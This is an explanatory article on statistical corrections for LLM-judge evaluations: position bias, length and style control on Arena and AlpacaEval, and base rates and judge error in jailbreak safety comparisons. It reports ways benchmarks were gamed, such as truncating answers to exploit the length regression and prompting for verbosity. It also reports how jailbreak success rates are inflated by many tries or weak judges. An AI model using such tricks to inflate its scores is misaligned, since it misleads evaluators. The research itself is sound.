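Dropping prompts on which the judge's verdict changes with the order can also exaggerate a lead. Suppose the judge's two verdicts on each prompt were independent, with A winning 76 percent of the time when shown first and 30 percent when shown second. A would win in both orders on 22.8 percent of prompts and B on 16.8 percent, so A would win 57.6 percent of the prompts that remain. On the Bradley–Terry scale, this lead is exactly twice the one estimated by keeping all the verdicts and including a position term.

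The position term treats the judge's bias as a quantity to estimate:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j + βo)))

Here o is 1 if model i's answer comes first and −1 if it comes second. The coefficient β is positive for a judge that favours the first answer. With two models, the evaluator can solve for both unknowns by hand:

- With A first, s_A − s_B + β = ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.153
- With A second, s_A − s_B − β = ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.847

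Half the sum of the two equations gives a gap of 0.153 between the models, and half the difference gives β = 1.00. Without the bias, A should beat B 53.8 percent of the time.

If these two models had met in only one order, the evaluator would have one equation and two unknowns. A score of 76 percent could mean that A is much better or that the judge leans heavily towards the first answer. Cai and colleagues show that a larger table can sometimes solve this problem even if each pair appears in only one order. Suppose A comes before B, B before C, and C before A. Adding the three log-odds cancels all the scores and leaves 3β:

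(s_A − s_B + β) + (s_B − s_C + β) + (s_C − s_A + β) = 3β

This works only if the Bradley–Terry assumptions hold. If the judge really preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, that circular preference would appear as position bias in the model's estimates. Showing each pair in both orders avoids the problem.

### What random order leaves behind

Random order is enough when each pair is compared many times and the evaluator only wants to know which model is ahead. If the judge follows the formula above, averaging over the two orders never ranks the weaker model higher, apart from chance. Each judge has to see each pair in both orders about equally often. If one judge always sees A first and another always sees A second, the totals look balanced, but the judges' biases won't cancel if they differ in size.

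The size of the lead is less reliable, because averaging pulls it towards zero. For models of nearly equal quality, Liu and colleagues derive that the gap on the Bradley–Terry scale shrinks by a factor of about

1 − D²

where D is the judge's lean between equally good answers. In the invented example, D is 0.46 and the factor is 0.79. It reduces the gap from 0.153 to 0.120, or from 27 Elo points to 21.

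A stronger bias shrinks the measured gap much more. If a judge picks the first of two equal answers 90 percent of the time, D is 0.8 and only 36 percent of a small gap remains. Suppose this judge would prefer A on 70 percent of prompts without position bias. Averaged over both orders, its verdicts favor A only 58 percent of the time. A developer who had promised to release A only if it won 60 percent would hold it back because of the judge's bias.

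A position term corrects the estimated gap between models, but it can't recover all the information lost to the judge's bias. If the evaluator ignores position, detecting a given gap between nearly equal models takes about 7.7 times as many random-order verdicts with this judge as with an unbiased one. Including the position term reduces that to about 2.8 times. Using a less biased judge may cost less than collecting the extra verdicts.

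Dilution also distorts the spacing between several models. Cai and colleagues point out that averaged verdicts generally don't fit a Bradley–Terry model, because the gaps between models are no longer additive. Suppose A is one unit stronger than B, B is one unit stronger than C, and the judge's β is 2. After averaging, A beats B 61 percent of the time, and B beats C equally often. From those rates, a Bradley–Terry model would predict that A beats C 71 percent of the time, but the averaged figure is 74 percent. If every pair meets equally often, the expected order of the three is still correct.

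Ignoring position can cause a different problem when evaluators combine several judges. Some rating methods give each judge a sensitivity, γ, that multiplies the difference between two models' scores. The closer γ is to zero, the less the judge responds to quality, so evaluators may give judges with a low γ less weight or drop them. But a method that ignores position can assign a low γ to a judge that is biased toward one position, even though the judge is sensitive to quality.

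Liu and colleagues tested this on the 990 questions. They used 594 questions to estimate the models' scores and each judge's position bias, then a separate 198 to estimate each judge's sensitivity with and without accounting for that bias. Accounting for it raised the sensitivity estimate from 0.36 to 0.67 for Llama 4 Scout and from 0.29 to 0.61 for Gemma 3n E4B. Across 15 judges, the ratio of the two estimates closely followed 1 − D², with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale.

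Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results didn't fully correct for the order effect. Llama 4 Scout retained 54 percent of its corrected sensitivity and Gemma 3n E4B retained 71 percent, while the median across judges was 93 percent.

The correction would also change which judges an evaluator drops. When Liu's team included position, the group of three least sensitive judges changed on three of four datasets. On UltraFeedback, a set of model answers to varied instructions, Mixtral-8x7B moved from 19th to 15th of 20 judges. Some low ratings were correct, however. In the test on the 990 questions, Mixtral-8x7B and a DeepSeek model that chose the first answer in more than 99 percent of its verdicts both had an estimated sensitivity of zero even after the correction. The team left both out of the 15-judge comparison, along with GLM-4.5-Air, because their ratios were zero or undefined.

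### A new leader on MT-Bench

The clearest documented change of leader comes from the same paper, in which Liu and colleagues analysed 9,706 verdicts from 20 judges on six models' answers to the 80 prompts in MT-Bench. A rating method that gave each judge a sensitivity but ignored position ranked Anthropic's claude-v1 first and GPT-4 second. Adding only a position term for each judge put GPT-4 first. Their full method also adjusts for answer length and for judges' preference for their own model family.

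The researchers fitted a separate ranking to 1,689 human votes on the same answers, and it matched the corrected ranking for all six models. The uncorrected ranking differed only in the order of the top two.

Liu's team don't report the size of the gap between GPT-4 and claude-v1 in this reversal, or an interval for it, so the two models may have been almost level in both fits. The nearest measure of uncertainty covers all six models together. When the team used the scores to predict human votes, the position term reduced the average log loss, a measure of prediction error, from 0.5687 to 0.5604. The 95 percent interval for this reduction of 0.0083 is 0.0022 to 0.0140, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. But it is only about 1.5 percent, and it doesn't show how secure GPT-4's lead is.

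Uneven ordering may explain why claude-v1 did better before the correction. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, found that claude-v1 came second far more often than first in their MT-Bench data, while llama-13b had the opposite imbalance. They also estimated an average bias towards the second answer (coefficient −0.165). Together, the ordering and the bias would give claude-v1 extra wins. But the two teams used different sets of verdicts, so this is only a guess about Liu's result.

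Even the direction of that average bias is slightly uncertain, because the printed 95 percent interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero. The plus sign is probably a misprint, since −0.165 is almost exactly halfway between −0.253 and −0.076. Katoch's team also compared rankings before and after correcting for position, length and family together, and found a Kendall's tau of 0.80. This means that one pair of models in ten changed order, but tau alone isn't enough to tell how many changes came from position.

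Cai and colleagues tested the effect of uneven ordering more directly, using the five judges on Chatbot Arena whose verdicts changed most often when the answers swapped places. For each pair of models, they kept all the verdicts with one particular model first but only 5 percent of those in the opposite order. Ratings that pooled the verdicts and ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, while ratings with a position term for each judge remained stable on all three benchmarks. The choice of judges makes this a severe test, but such imbalances do occur in practice, as in the original display order of PandaLM, one of the three benchmarks.

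The position term assumes that a judge has the same bias on every pair, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Cai's team simulated judges whose bias varied between pairs of models, with a standard deviation of up to 1 on the same scale as β. At a standard deviation of 1, Kendall's tau between the estimated and true rankings fell from about 0.98 to 0.93, which was still better than a similar method without a position term.

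### The order of options in a rubric

Scoring each answer separately removes any effect of answer order, but the order of the scoring instructions could still matter. A judge often works from a rubric, a list that describes what each score from 1 to 5 means. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of that list matters by giving six open-weight judges the same rubrics with the scores in different orders, so that each score appeared equally often in each position.

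A judge with no position bias would choose each of the five positions 20 percent of the time. On a set of news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 27.8 percent of the time, and Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31.4 percent of the time. GPT-OSS-120B chose each position at close to the same rate.

The researchers then ranked four answers to each prompt twice, once using the average score over ten rubric orders and once using ten readings of the rubric in its normal order. The top answer differed on 15 to 41 percent of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. This matters if a developer uses the judge to choose one answer to show a user or to reward during training.

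These percentages apply to single prompts and to the order of a rubric. They don't mean that 15 to 41 percent of model rankings would have a new leader, or that swapping two answers would have the same effect. Over a whole test set, a model may gain first place on some prompts and lose it on others, leaving its average almost unchanged.

Some of the changes may also have come from breaking ties. When the rubric order is fixed and scores are whole numbers from 1 to 5, two of the four answers can easily share the top score. Averaging over ten orders will often separate them. This could help explain why GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, still had a different top answer on 21 to 38 percent of prompts. Xu and colleagues attribute its changes to variation on individual items.

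Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options reduced the bias by only about 1 percent. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. Averaging over different orders improved agreement with human scores, mainly for strongly biased judges, and random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave about 85 percent. Asking ten times in the same order gave only 8 percent of that improvement, because the judges mostly repeated the same scores.

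## Adjusting for length and style

An evaluator can measure position bias by swapping the order of two answers, because the swap leaves the answers unchanged. Length and formatting are harder to adjust for, since they are part of the answer. A judge who prefers a long, neatly formatted answer may be reacting to its appearance or to the extra information in it, and the evaluator can't tell which from the verdict alone.

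Evaluators started adjusting for length because a developer could raise a model's score by prompting it for longer answers, without improving the model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how easy this was on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo judges each model's answers to 805 prompts against baseline answers, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The baseline model beat its own ordinary answers 64.3 percent of the time when told to answer in as much detail as possible, but only 22.9 percent when told to be concise. Asking for detail also raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7 to 24.4 percent, far above an older GPT-4's 15.8 percent.

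### Arena's style control

Arena's remedy is style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced when the research group LMSYS ran the site. It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model, for an answer's length in tokens (words or parts of words) and for its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j + c_1z_1 + c_2z_2 + c_3z_3 + c_4z_4)))

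Each z compares the two answers on one feature:

z = (feature_i − feature_j) / (feature_i + feature_j)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Twenty extra tokens give a z of 0.33 if the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 if they have 520 and 500. LMSYS then rescaled each z so that the coefficients could be compared, and fitted the strengths s and the style coefficients c together.

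Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, being one standard deviation longer adds about 43 Elo points. Suppose model A beats model B 55 percent of the time, and A's answers are always longer by that amount. A's lead in log-odds is 0.201 before the adjustment and 0.201 − 0.249 = −0.048 after it, which puts B ahead and gives A an expected win rate of 48.8 percent at equal length.

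The adjustment rearranged the August 2024 leaderboard. The table shows the overall ranks of some of the models. Several models could share a rank.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
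| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After adjustment for length and style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the largest models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had tied with the two small models for sixth place, rose to fourth, and on hard prompts it moved from second to a tie for first. Which features to adjust for is also a convention. Gemini 1.5 Pro rises with adjustment for length alone, falls with adjustment for formatting alone, and stays tenth with both.

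Those rankings are now out of date, but Arena now normally uses style control when it ranks models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site switched its search board to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there, which implies that style control was already the default elsewhere. In May 2026, Arena added two more terms for votes from a new kind of session. One corrects for position, and the other corrects for the advantage a model had when another model from the same developer had written the earlier part of the conversation.

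The changelog doesn't include how far style control moves the models of 2026, but Arena has released the full history of its text, vision, search and document boards with and without it, so anyone can subtract one score from the other to get a model's shift. As a rough estimate, if the 2024 coefficient still held, a model whose answers were on average half a standard deviation longer than its opponents' would lose about 22 points. That could change the order at the top of Arena's text board of November 22, where 34 points separated first place from fifteenth.

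### AlpacaEval's win rate at equal length

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For a model m, a baseline b and a prompt x, they fitted

P(m beats b on x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_m − s_b + c_m L + (d_m − d_b)g_x)))

L = tanh((length_m − length_b) / standard deviation of that difference)

Tanh flattens large differences, so an answer one standard deviation longer has an L of 0.76 and one three standard deviations longer has an L of 0.995. The term g_x measures how hard the prompt is for the baseline, and d lets the effect of that difficulty vary between models. To get the length-controlled win rate, the evaluator sets L to zero, calculates the probability for each prompt and averages the results. Arena fits one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate one, c_m, for each.

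On the leaderboard of March 2024, the adjustment helped models with short answers, many of which had private weights. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0 to 40.4 percent. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 15.8 to 30.2 percent and climbed 20 places. An open model from Snorkel, whose answers were more than twice as long as those from that version of GPT-4, fell from 34.9 to 30.0 percent, which moved it from ahead of Claude 3 Opus to more than ten points behind.

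The adjusted score was much harder to inflate. The baseline's results under the concise and detailed instructions now ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent, but asking for detail still raised Claude 2.1's score from 25.3 to 30.3 percent.

An adjustment can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to the answers' short length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The altered set of answers scored 3.7 percent without length control and 25.9 percent with it. A penalty on large values of c_m reduced the adjusted score to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the unadjusted one.

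### Padding and substance

People who favour adjustment see length as a confounder, a feature that affects the verdict without improving the answer. Opponents reply that extra length often makes an answer good. Suppose one model adds "as experts have long recognized" to every claim about a painkiller, and another adds a warning that the drug is dangerous for people with liver disease. Both additions may win votes, but only the warning improves the answer. If the two answers are equally long, the length term subtracts the same amount from each.

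Both additions lie on a causal path from the model through length to the verdict. Dubois and colleagues call length an undesirable mediator, a step on that path whose influence they want to remove. Whether it is undesirable depends on what the evaluator wants to measure, which a regression can't determine. LMSYS also pointed out that something else may cause both length and quality. For example, a model that works through a reasoning problem step by step writes more and is more likely to get it right.

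*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives one example where correcting for length helps and one where it hurts. Some pairs in LLMBar, a set of answer pairs with human verdicts, contain a worse answer that looks attractive. In one group of these pairs, GPT-4o mini preferred the longer answer 40 percent of the time, while people preferred it only 13 percent of the time. Correcting for length and format raised the judge's agreement with people from 58 to 86 percent. In SummEval, a set of news summaries with human scores, people as well as the judge tended to give longer summaries higher scores. After correcting for length, the ranking identified 43 percent of the best summaries, down from 52 percent.

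The LLMBar correction relied on human verdicts to set the discount for length, so it doesn't show that an evaluator could have found the right discount without those verdicts.

Other evidence is similarly divided. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that model judges' preferences didn't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, which suggests that a model can win comparisons without improving in ways that matter. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) splits a win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, and "information mass", the amount of information in an answer. Its experiments indicate that length affects verdicts through information mass. If so, removing the effect of length also removes credit for giving the reader more information.

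Dubois and colleagues supported their adjustment by showing that it raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07). Arena didn't yet have style control, so its rankings still reflected any preference voters had for longer answers. The result suggests that GPT-4 Turbo rewarded length more than people did, but it doesn't show that people should have ignored length.

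The same dispute arises for every feature an evaluator adds. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone but acknowledged that a positive tone may be correlated with answer quality. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time. This adjustment makes sense for comparing the texts, but someone choosing a chatbot for a busy help desk may care a great deal about speed.

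### Why comparisons alone can't separate the two

Xu and colleagues proved that when each answer has its own unknown quality, no number of comparisons can reveal how much of its success comes from a judge's taste for a feature such as elaboration. Let q be an answer's quality, let x be 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, and let c be the judge's taste for elaboration. Leaving out the position term, the model is

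P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q_a − q_b + c(x_a − x_b))))

If we add any number d to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract d from c, the judge's bias toward elaborate answers, the predicted verdicts stay the same. For example, if an elaborate answer beats a terse one 60 percent of the time, the total gap between them is 0.405 in log-odds. The answers may be equally good and the judge biased by 0.405, or the judge may be unbiased and the elaborate answer better by 0.405. The elaborate answer may even be worse by 0.195, with a bias of 0.6.

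The researchers checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts. When they moved c by up to 1 in either direction and refitted the qualities each time, the log-likelihood changed by 0.0000. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help.

A program can still print a "debiased" score because it includes a prior, an assumption about which values are likely before any data come in. The usual prior pulls all the values towards zero, which treats quality as unrelated to elaboration, so the program attributes most of elaborate answers' advantage to bias. In simulations, this helped when quality and elaboration were nearly unrelated, but did harm once their correlation passed a threshold that varied between 0.22 and 0.60 with the set-up.

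The proof covers answers that each have one fixed value of the feature. Arena and AlpacaEval rate models, whose answers vary in length from prompt to prompt, so their regressions can estimate a length coefficient by checking whether a model wins more often when its answer is relatively long. This avoids the exact mathematical problem, but the adjustment still depends on the variation in length being unrelated to the variation in quality. A model may write more on the prompts where it can give more useful information, and then the coefficient includes some real quality. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and planned randomized trials.

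### Fifteen judges and two better designs

To find out which judges need correcting, Xu and colleagues built short overviews of the Moon from true and false statements. Half of the overviews had an authoritative-sounding but empty clause after each statement. Each set had 30 overviews, five of which contained no false statements. They measured how many of those five each judge ranked in the top five, with and without a correction for elaboration. The table shows nine of the 15 judges.

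| Judge | Sets | Estimated taste for elaboration | Share of best five found | Share found after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 1.78 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | 1.45 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 1.32 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
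| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The five cheap judges at the top of the table had a strong bias, and correcting it improved the rankings they all produced, though only Llama and Qwen had enough sets for a significant result. The stronger judges identified all five of the best overviews without the correction. Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly preferred terse answers, and the correction made its ranking worse. Judges marked down obvious filler, so they were not rewarding length itself.

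Xu and colleagues describe verbosity bias as absent in frontier judges, but their evidence is thin. They tested each of these judges on one to three sets, and a strong model can easily recognize an overview with no false statements. Taken at face value, Claude Sonnet 4.6's coefficient of 0.46 would mean it picks the more elaborate of two equally good answers 61 percent of the time. A bias of that size could decide a comparison between two closely matched models.

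The most informative of the proposed designs has the judge compare a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. Because the two versions are equal in quality, the verdicts directly measure the judge's taste in style. With 40 such pairs, changing c by the same amounts as before altered the fit by 172.7 units instead of zero. The method depends on rewriting an answer without making it better or worse. This is easy when adding empty clauses about the Moon, but much harder with a condolence letter, whose quality depends mostly on its wording.

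In the other design, which needs no rewriting, an evaluator collects trusted verdicts from people or a stronger judge on a few pairs, and applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected one does. In 6,000 trials with ten trusted verdicts each, no harmful correction passed this test. However, where elaboration really was spurious, only 34 percent of corrections passed with ten verdicts, and 59 percent with 40.

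Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes an optional setting that measures substance directly by checking individual claims in the answers against web sources. The results have a weight of 25 percent in the score, and Arena has labelled more than two million claims for the setting. This check can catch a confident falsehood that a length term would miss, but it can't replace preference votes, because a model can avoid false claims by making no claims at all.

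### When to report both scores

An evaluator should publish both the adjusted and unadjusted scores whenever the adjustment changes the order of two models or moves one across a threshold. The unadjusted score shows which model's answers people prefer as written, while the adjusted score estimates which they would prefer if the measured style features were equal. The adjusted score is useful to a developer who can change answer length with a simple instruction.

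A gap between the scores shows how much of a model's lead is associated with the measured features, not how much of it is undeserved. In the example where A's win rate drops from 55 to 48.8 percent, someone still has to read a sample of A's longer answers to find out whether the extra text is useful. A small gap doesn't prove that style had no effect, because effects can cancel out, as they did for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

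Adjusting for length can distort safety comparisons, because refusals are often short and warnings add length. If judges dislike refusals, a length term may attribute some of the losses to brevity and raise the score of a model that refuses too often. It may also lower the score of a model that adds necessary warnings. The evaluator can check for this by recalculating the scores, with and without the length term, after removing the prompts that either model refused, and by having experts judge whether the warnings were needed.

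## Removing base rates and judge error in safety comparisons

Safety evaluators often remove a model's base rate of harmful answers from its score, much as preference scores are adjusted for length and style. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 2 percent of unmodified prompts and 10 percent of adversarial ones, while model B does so for 10 percent and 20 percent.

| | Model A | Model B | Worse model |
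|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified prompts | 2% | 10% | B |
| Adversarial prompts | 10% | 20% | B |
| Absolute rise | 8 points | 10 points | B |
| Ratio | 5 | 2 | A |

For someone choosing a model that hostile users will have access to, the final level of harmful answers matters most, because a harmful answer does the same damage whether or not the attack caused it. The absolute rise is the number of extra harmful answers the attack causes per 100 prompts. The ratio shows how well a model's ordinary safety holds up under attack, and A's holds up worse.

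The ratio is the easiest of these to misread. If A's base rate rose from 2 to 5 percent and its 10 percent rate stayed the same, its ratio would fall from 5 to 2, although A would be no safer. A low base rate also makes the ratio very uncertain. If A's 2 percent comes from two harmful answers in 100, the 95 percent interval for its base rate runs from about 0.2 to 7 percent. The true ratio could then be anywhere from 1.4 to about 40, even if the 10 percent were exact.

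The absolute rise can mislead when the starting rate is high. A model that goes from 90 to 98 percent unsafe answers has the same 8-point rise as A, but it has lost four-fifths of its safe answers. If evaluators publish both rates, readers can calculate any of these measures, which they can't do from the difference alone.

### Subtracting base rates from real results

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested three small open models on 50 harmful requests. They sent each request unmodified and with eight jailbreak methods, ways of getting a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. One of their scoring procedures, keyword matching, counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of the listed refusal phrases. The base rates below are theirs, and the other columns are calculated from their results.

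| Model | Base rate | Average over eight methods | Absolute rise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 30% | 86.75% | 56.75 points | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 73.5% | 65.5 points | 9.2 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0% | 44.75% | 44.75 points | undefined |

Vicuna is the least safe model when ranked by final level, but Qwen3 is the least safe when ranked by absolute rise. This reversal depends on the scoring procedure. With a trained classifier as the judge, Vicuna has the larger rise, at 23.5 points compared with 17.75 for Qwen3. With a language model as the judge, both models rise by 23.25 points, although Vicuna's final level is twice as high.

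These subtractions are rough because the base rates come from one answer per request, while some jailbreak methods were scored on the best of several tries. With one answer per request, Llama 2's base rate was zero under all three procedures. But when Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 answers to each unmodified request and counted a request as passing if any answer passed, the rate was 100 percent with keyword matching, 80 percent with the classifier and 50 percent with the language model. They recommend measuring the base rate with the same settings and number of tries as the attack.

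### When two attack success rates measure the same thing

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing, and measurement validity means that each observed rate measures its quantity accurately.

Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89 percent and another 31 percent. The 89 percent was in effect the share of requests for which at least one of 392 answers was harmful, while the 31 percent came from a single answer per request. If each answer has an independent 1 percent chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

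1 − (1 − p)^K

which is 1 percent for one try and 98 percent for 392. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to setting two-year survival on a new drug against three-year survival on the old one.

High base rates can be a sign of poor validity. In another study they examined, models gave supposedly harmful answers to between 31 and 52 percent of 160 unmodified prompts, and to 80 percent or more in some categories. Many of the prompts were innocent, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that answering two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline.

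Subtracting the base rate only partly corrects a safety test that includes innocent prompts. Suppose 30 of 100 prompts are innocent and a model always answers them. It answers none of the 70 harmful prompts at first and 14 of them under attack, so its measured answer rate rises from 30 to 44 percent. The 14-point difference leaves out the answers to innocent prompts, but the attack worked on 14 of the 70 harmful prompts, or 20 percent. Removing the innocent prompts from the test gives this figure directly.

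A different base rate matters when an evaluator wants to know whether a model is safe at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers how often a test would succeed against a model whose risk is acceptable. If an attack succeeds 90 percent of the time against unsafe models and 10 percent of the time against safe ones, a failed attempt is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If it succeeds 90 percent of the time against both, a failed attempt is no evidence either way. These illustrative rates show why a high attack success rate against unsafe models isn't enough to make a test informative.

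### Judge error that differs between models

The invented rates for A and B assumed that the judge labels every answer correctly. A real judge misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones, so that

observed rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Here p is the true rate of harmful answers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers it flags. If FPR differs between two models, the judge can rank them in the wrong order.

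| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful answers | 10% | 15% |
| TPR | 90% | 90% |
| FPR | 15% | 5% |
| Harmful answers flagged, as a share of all answers | 9% | 13.5% |
| Harmless answers flagged, as a share of all answers | 13.5% | 4.25% |
| Observed rate | 22.5% | 17.75% |

B gives more harmful answers, but A looks worse because the judge flags so many of its harmless ones. An evaluator who knows the error rates can recover the true rates by solving the formula for p:

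p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For A this gives (0.225 − 0.15)/0.75 = 0.10, and for B (0.1775 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.15.

The correction needs separate error rates for each model. If the evaluator used the average FPR of 10 percent for both, the formula would give 15.6 percent for A and 9.7 percent for B, which is still the wrong order. A judge that has the same error rates for both models can't reverse their order if TPR is higher than FPR. Its errors only shrink the gap, multiplying it by TPR − FPR.

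Shared judge errors can still move a model across a threshold. If the judge has a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent, a model that gives harmful answers 3 percent of the time has an observed rate of about 7.6 percent, so a developer with a 5 percent limit would hold it back. This judge overstates the rate of harmful answers when the true rate is below a third and understates it above that.

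Checking that a judge is equally accurate on both models isn't enough to make their measured rates of harmful answers comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each give harmful answers half the time, and a judge that classifies about 80 percent of each model's answers correctly. The measured rates of harmful answers are 60 and 46 percent. This happens if, for instance, the judge's true and false positive rates are 90 and 30 percent for the first model, and 76 and 16 percent for the second.

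Some evidence suggests that real judges behave this way. Chouldechova's team cite a report that two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. They also cite a test in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64 and 36 percent respectively. Changing the judge therefore changed which model looked safer. The figures don't show which judge was right, since that would require trusted labels for the same answers.

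Subtracting the base rate can remove some of the judge's error. If TPR and FPR are the same for unmodified and adversarial prompts, then

observed rise = (TPR − FPR) × true rise

The table applies this to the models whose true rates go from 2 to 10 percent and from 10 to 20 percent. The judge's TPR is 90 percent for both, and its FPR is 15 percent for A and 5 percent for B.

| | A, true | A, observed | B, true | B, observed |
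|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified prompts | 2% | 16.5% | 10% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial prompts | 10% | 22.5% | 20% | 22% |
| Absolute rise | 8 points | 6 points | 10 points | 8.5 points |
| Ratio | 5 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.6 |

The judge reverses the order of the models in every row except the absolute rise. The absolute rise loses this protection if the attack changes the judge's error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some jailbreak methods may produce garbled answers that judges mistake for harmful ones, which would raise the FPR only for adversarial prompts.

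### Three scoring procedures for the same attacks

Judges can also disagree because they define success differently. Nguyen's team used three judges: keyword matching, a classifier trained on human preferences, and the language model Qwen3-30B, which followed written criteria for how specific and convincing a harmful answer was. Averaged over the eight jailbreak methods and three models, the attack success rate was 68.3 percent with keyword matching, 20.0 percent with the classifier and 26.8 percent with Qwen3-30B. Including the unmodified requests in the average lowers these figures to 62.1, 17.9 and 24.7 percent.

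The ranking of the jailbreak methods depended heavily on the judge. One of the eight methods had the highest success rate under keyword matching (96.0 percent) and the classifier (62.7 percent) but the lowest under Qwen3-30B (2.7 percent). The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers to this method and found that 31 only restated the request. Keyword matching can count such an answer as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it gives no help with the request. But another method scored higher with Qwen3-30B (37.3 percent) than with the classifier (zero).

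The reversals in this study concern jailbreak methods. Ranked by average attack success rate, the models came out in the order Vicuna, Qwen3, Llama 2 under all three procedures, and Nguyen and colleagues state that they found no reversal among the models. Their results therefore don't support the claim that the scoring procedure decides which model is safer. They don't rule it out either, because the study covers three models and 50 requests, without repeated runs or an independent check of Qwen3-30B's verdicts.

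A judge's errors also accumulate over repeated tries. In an illustration by Nguyen's team, a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, independently each time. If each request gets 50 tries and one flagged answer counts as a success, almost 40 percent of requests will count as successes even if every answer is harmless. The FPR in the correction formula must therefore be the rate for the whole procedure, including the choice of the best answer.

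### When correcting a win rate makes the ranking worse

Epidemiologists have used the inverted formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to accuracy scores and win rates. For a win rate, p is the share of comparisons in which people prefer the model. TPR is the share of those wins that the judge also awards to the model, and FPR is the share of the model's losses that the judge counts as wins.

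To estimate the two error rates, people label a sample of comparisons called a calibration set. If the judge has given verdicts on n items, and people have labelled m₁ positive and m₀ negative items for calibration, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

where o is the observed rate. The three terms in the numerator are the noise in the judged sample, in the FPR estimate and in the TPR estimate. Dividing by (TPR − FPR)² magnifies all of them, so the correction is noisiest when the judge is poor.

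Suppose models A and B, with true rates of 10 and 15 percent, have 1,000 judged answers each, and people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers from each model. The standard error of the corrected rate is 4.7 points for A and 2.7 points for B. The 5-point difference between the models has a standard error of 5.4 points, so the evaluator still can't tell which is safer.

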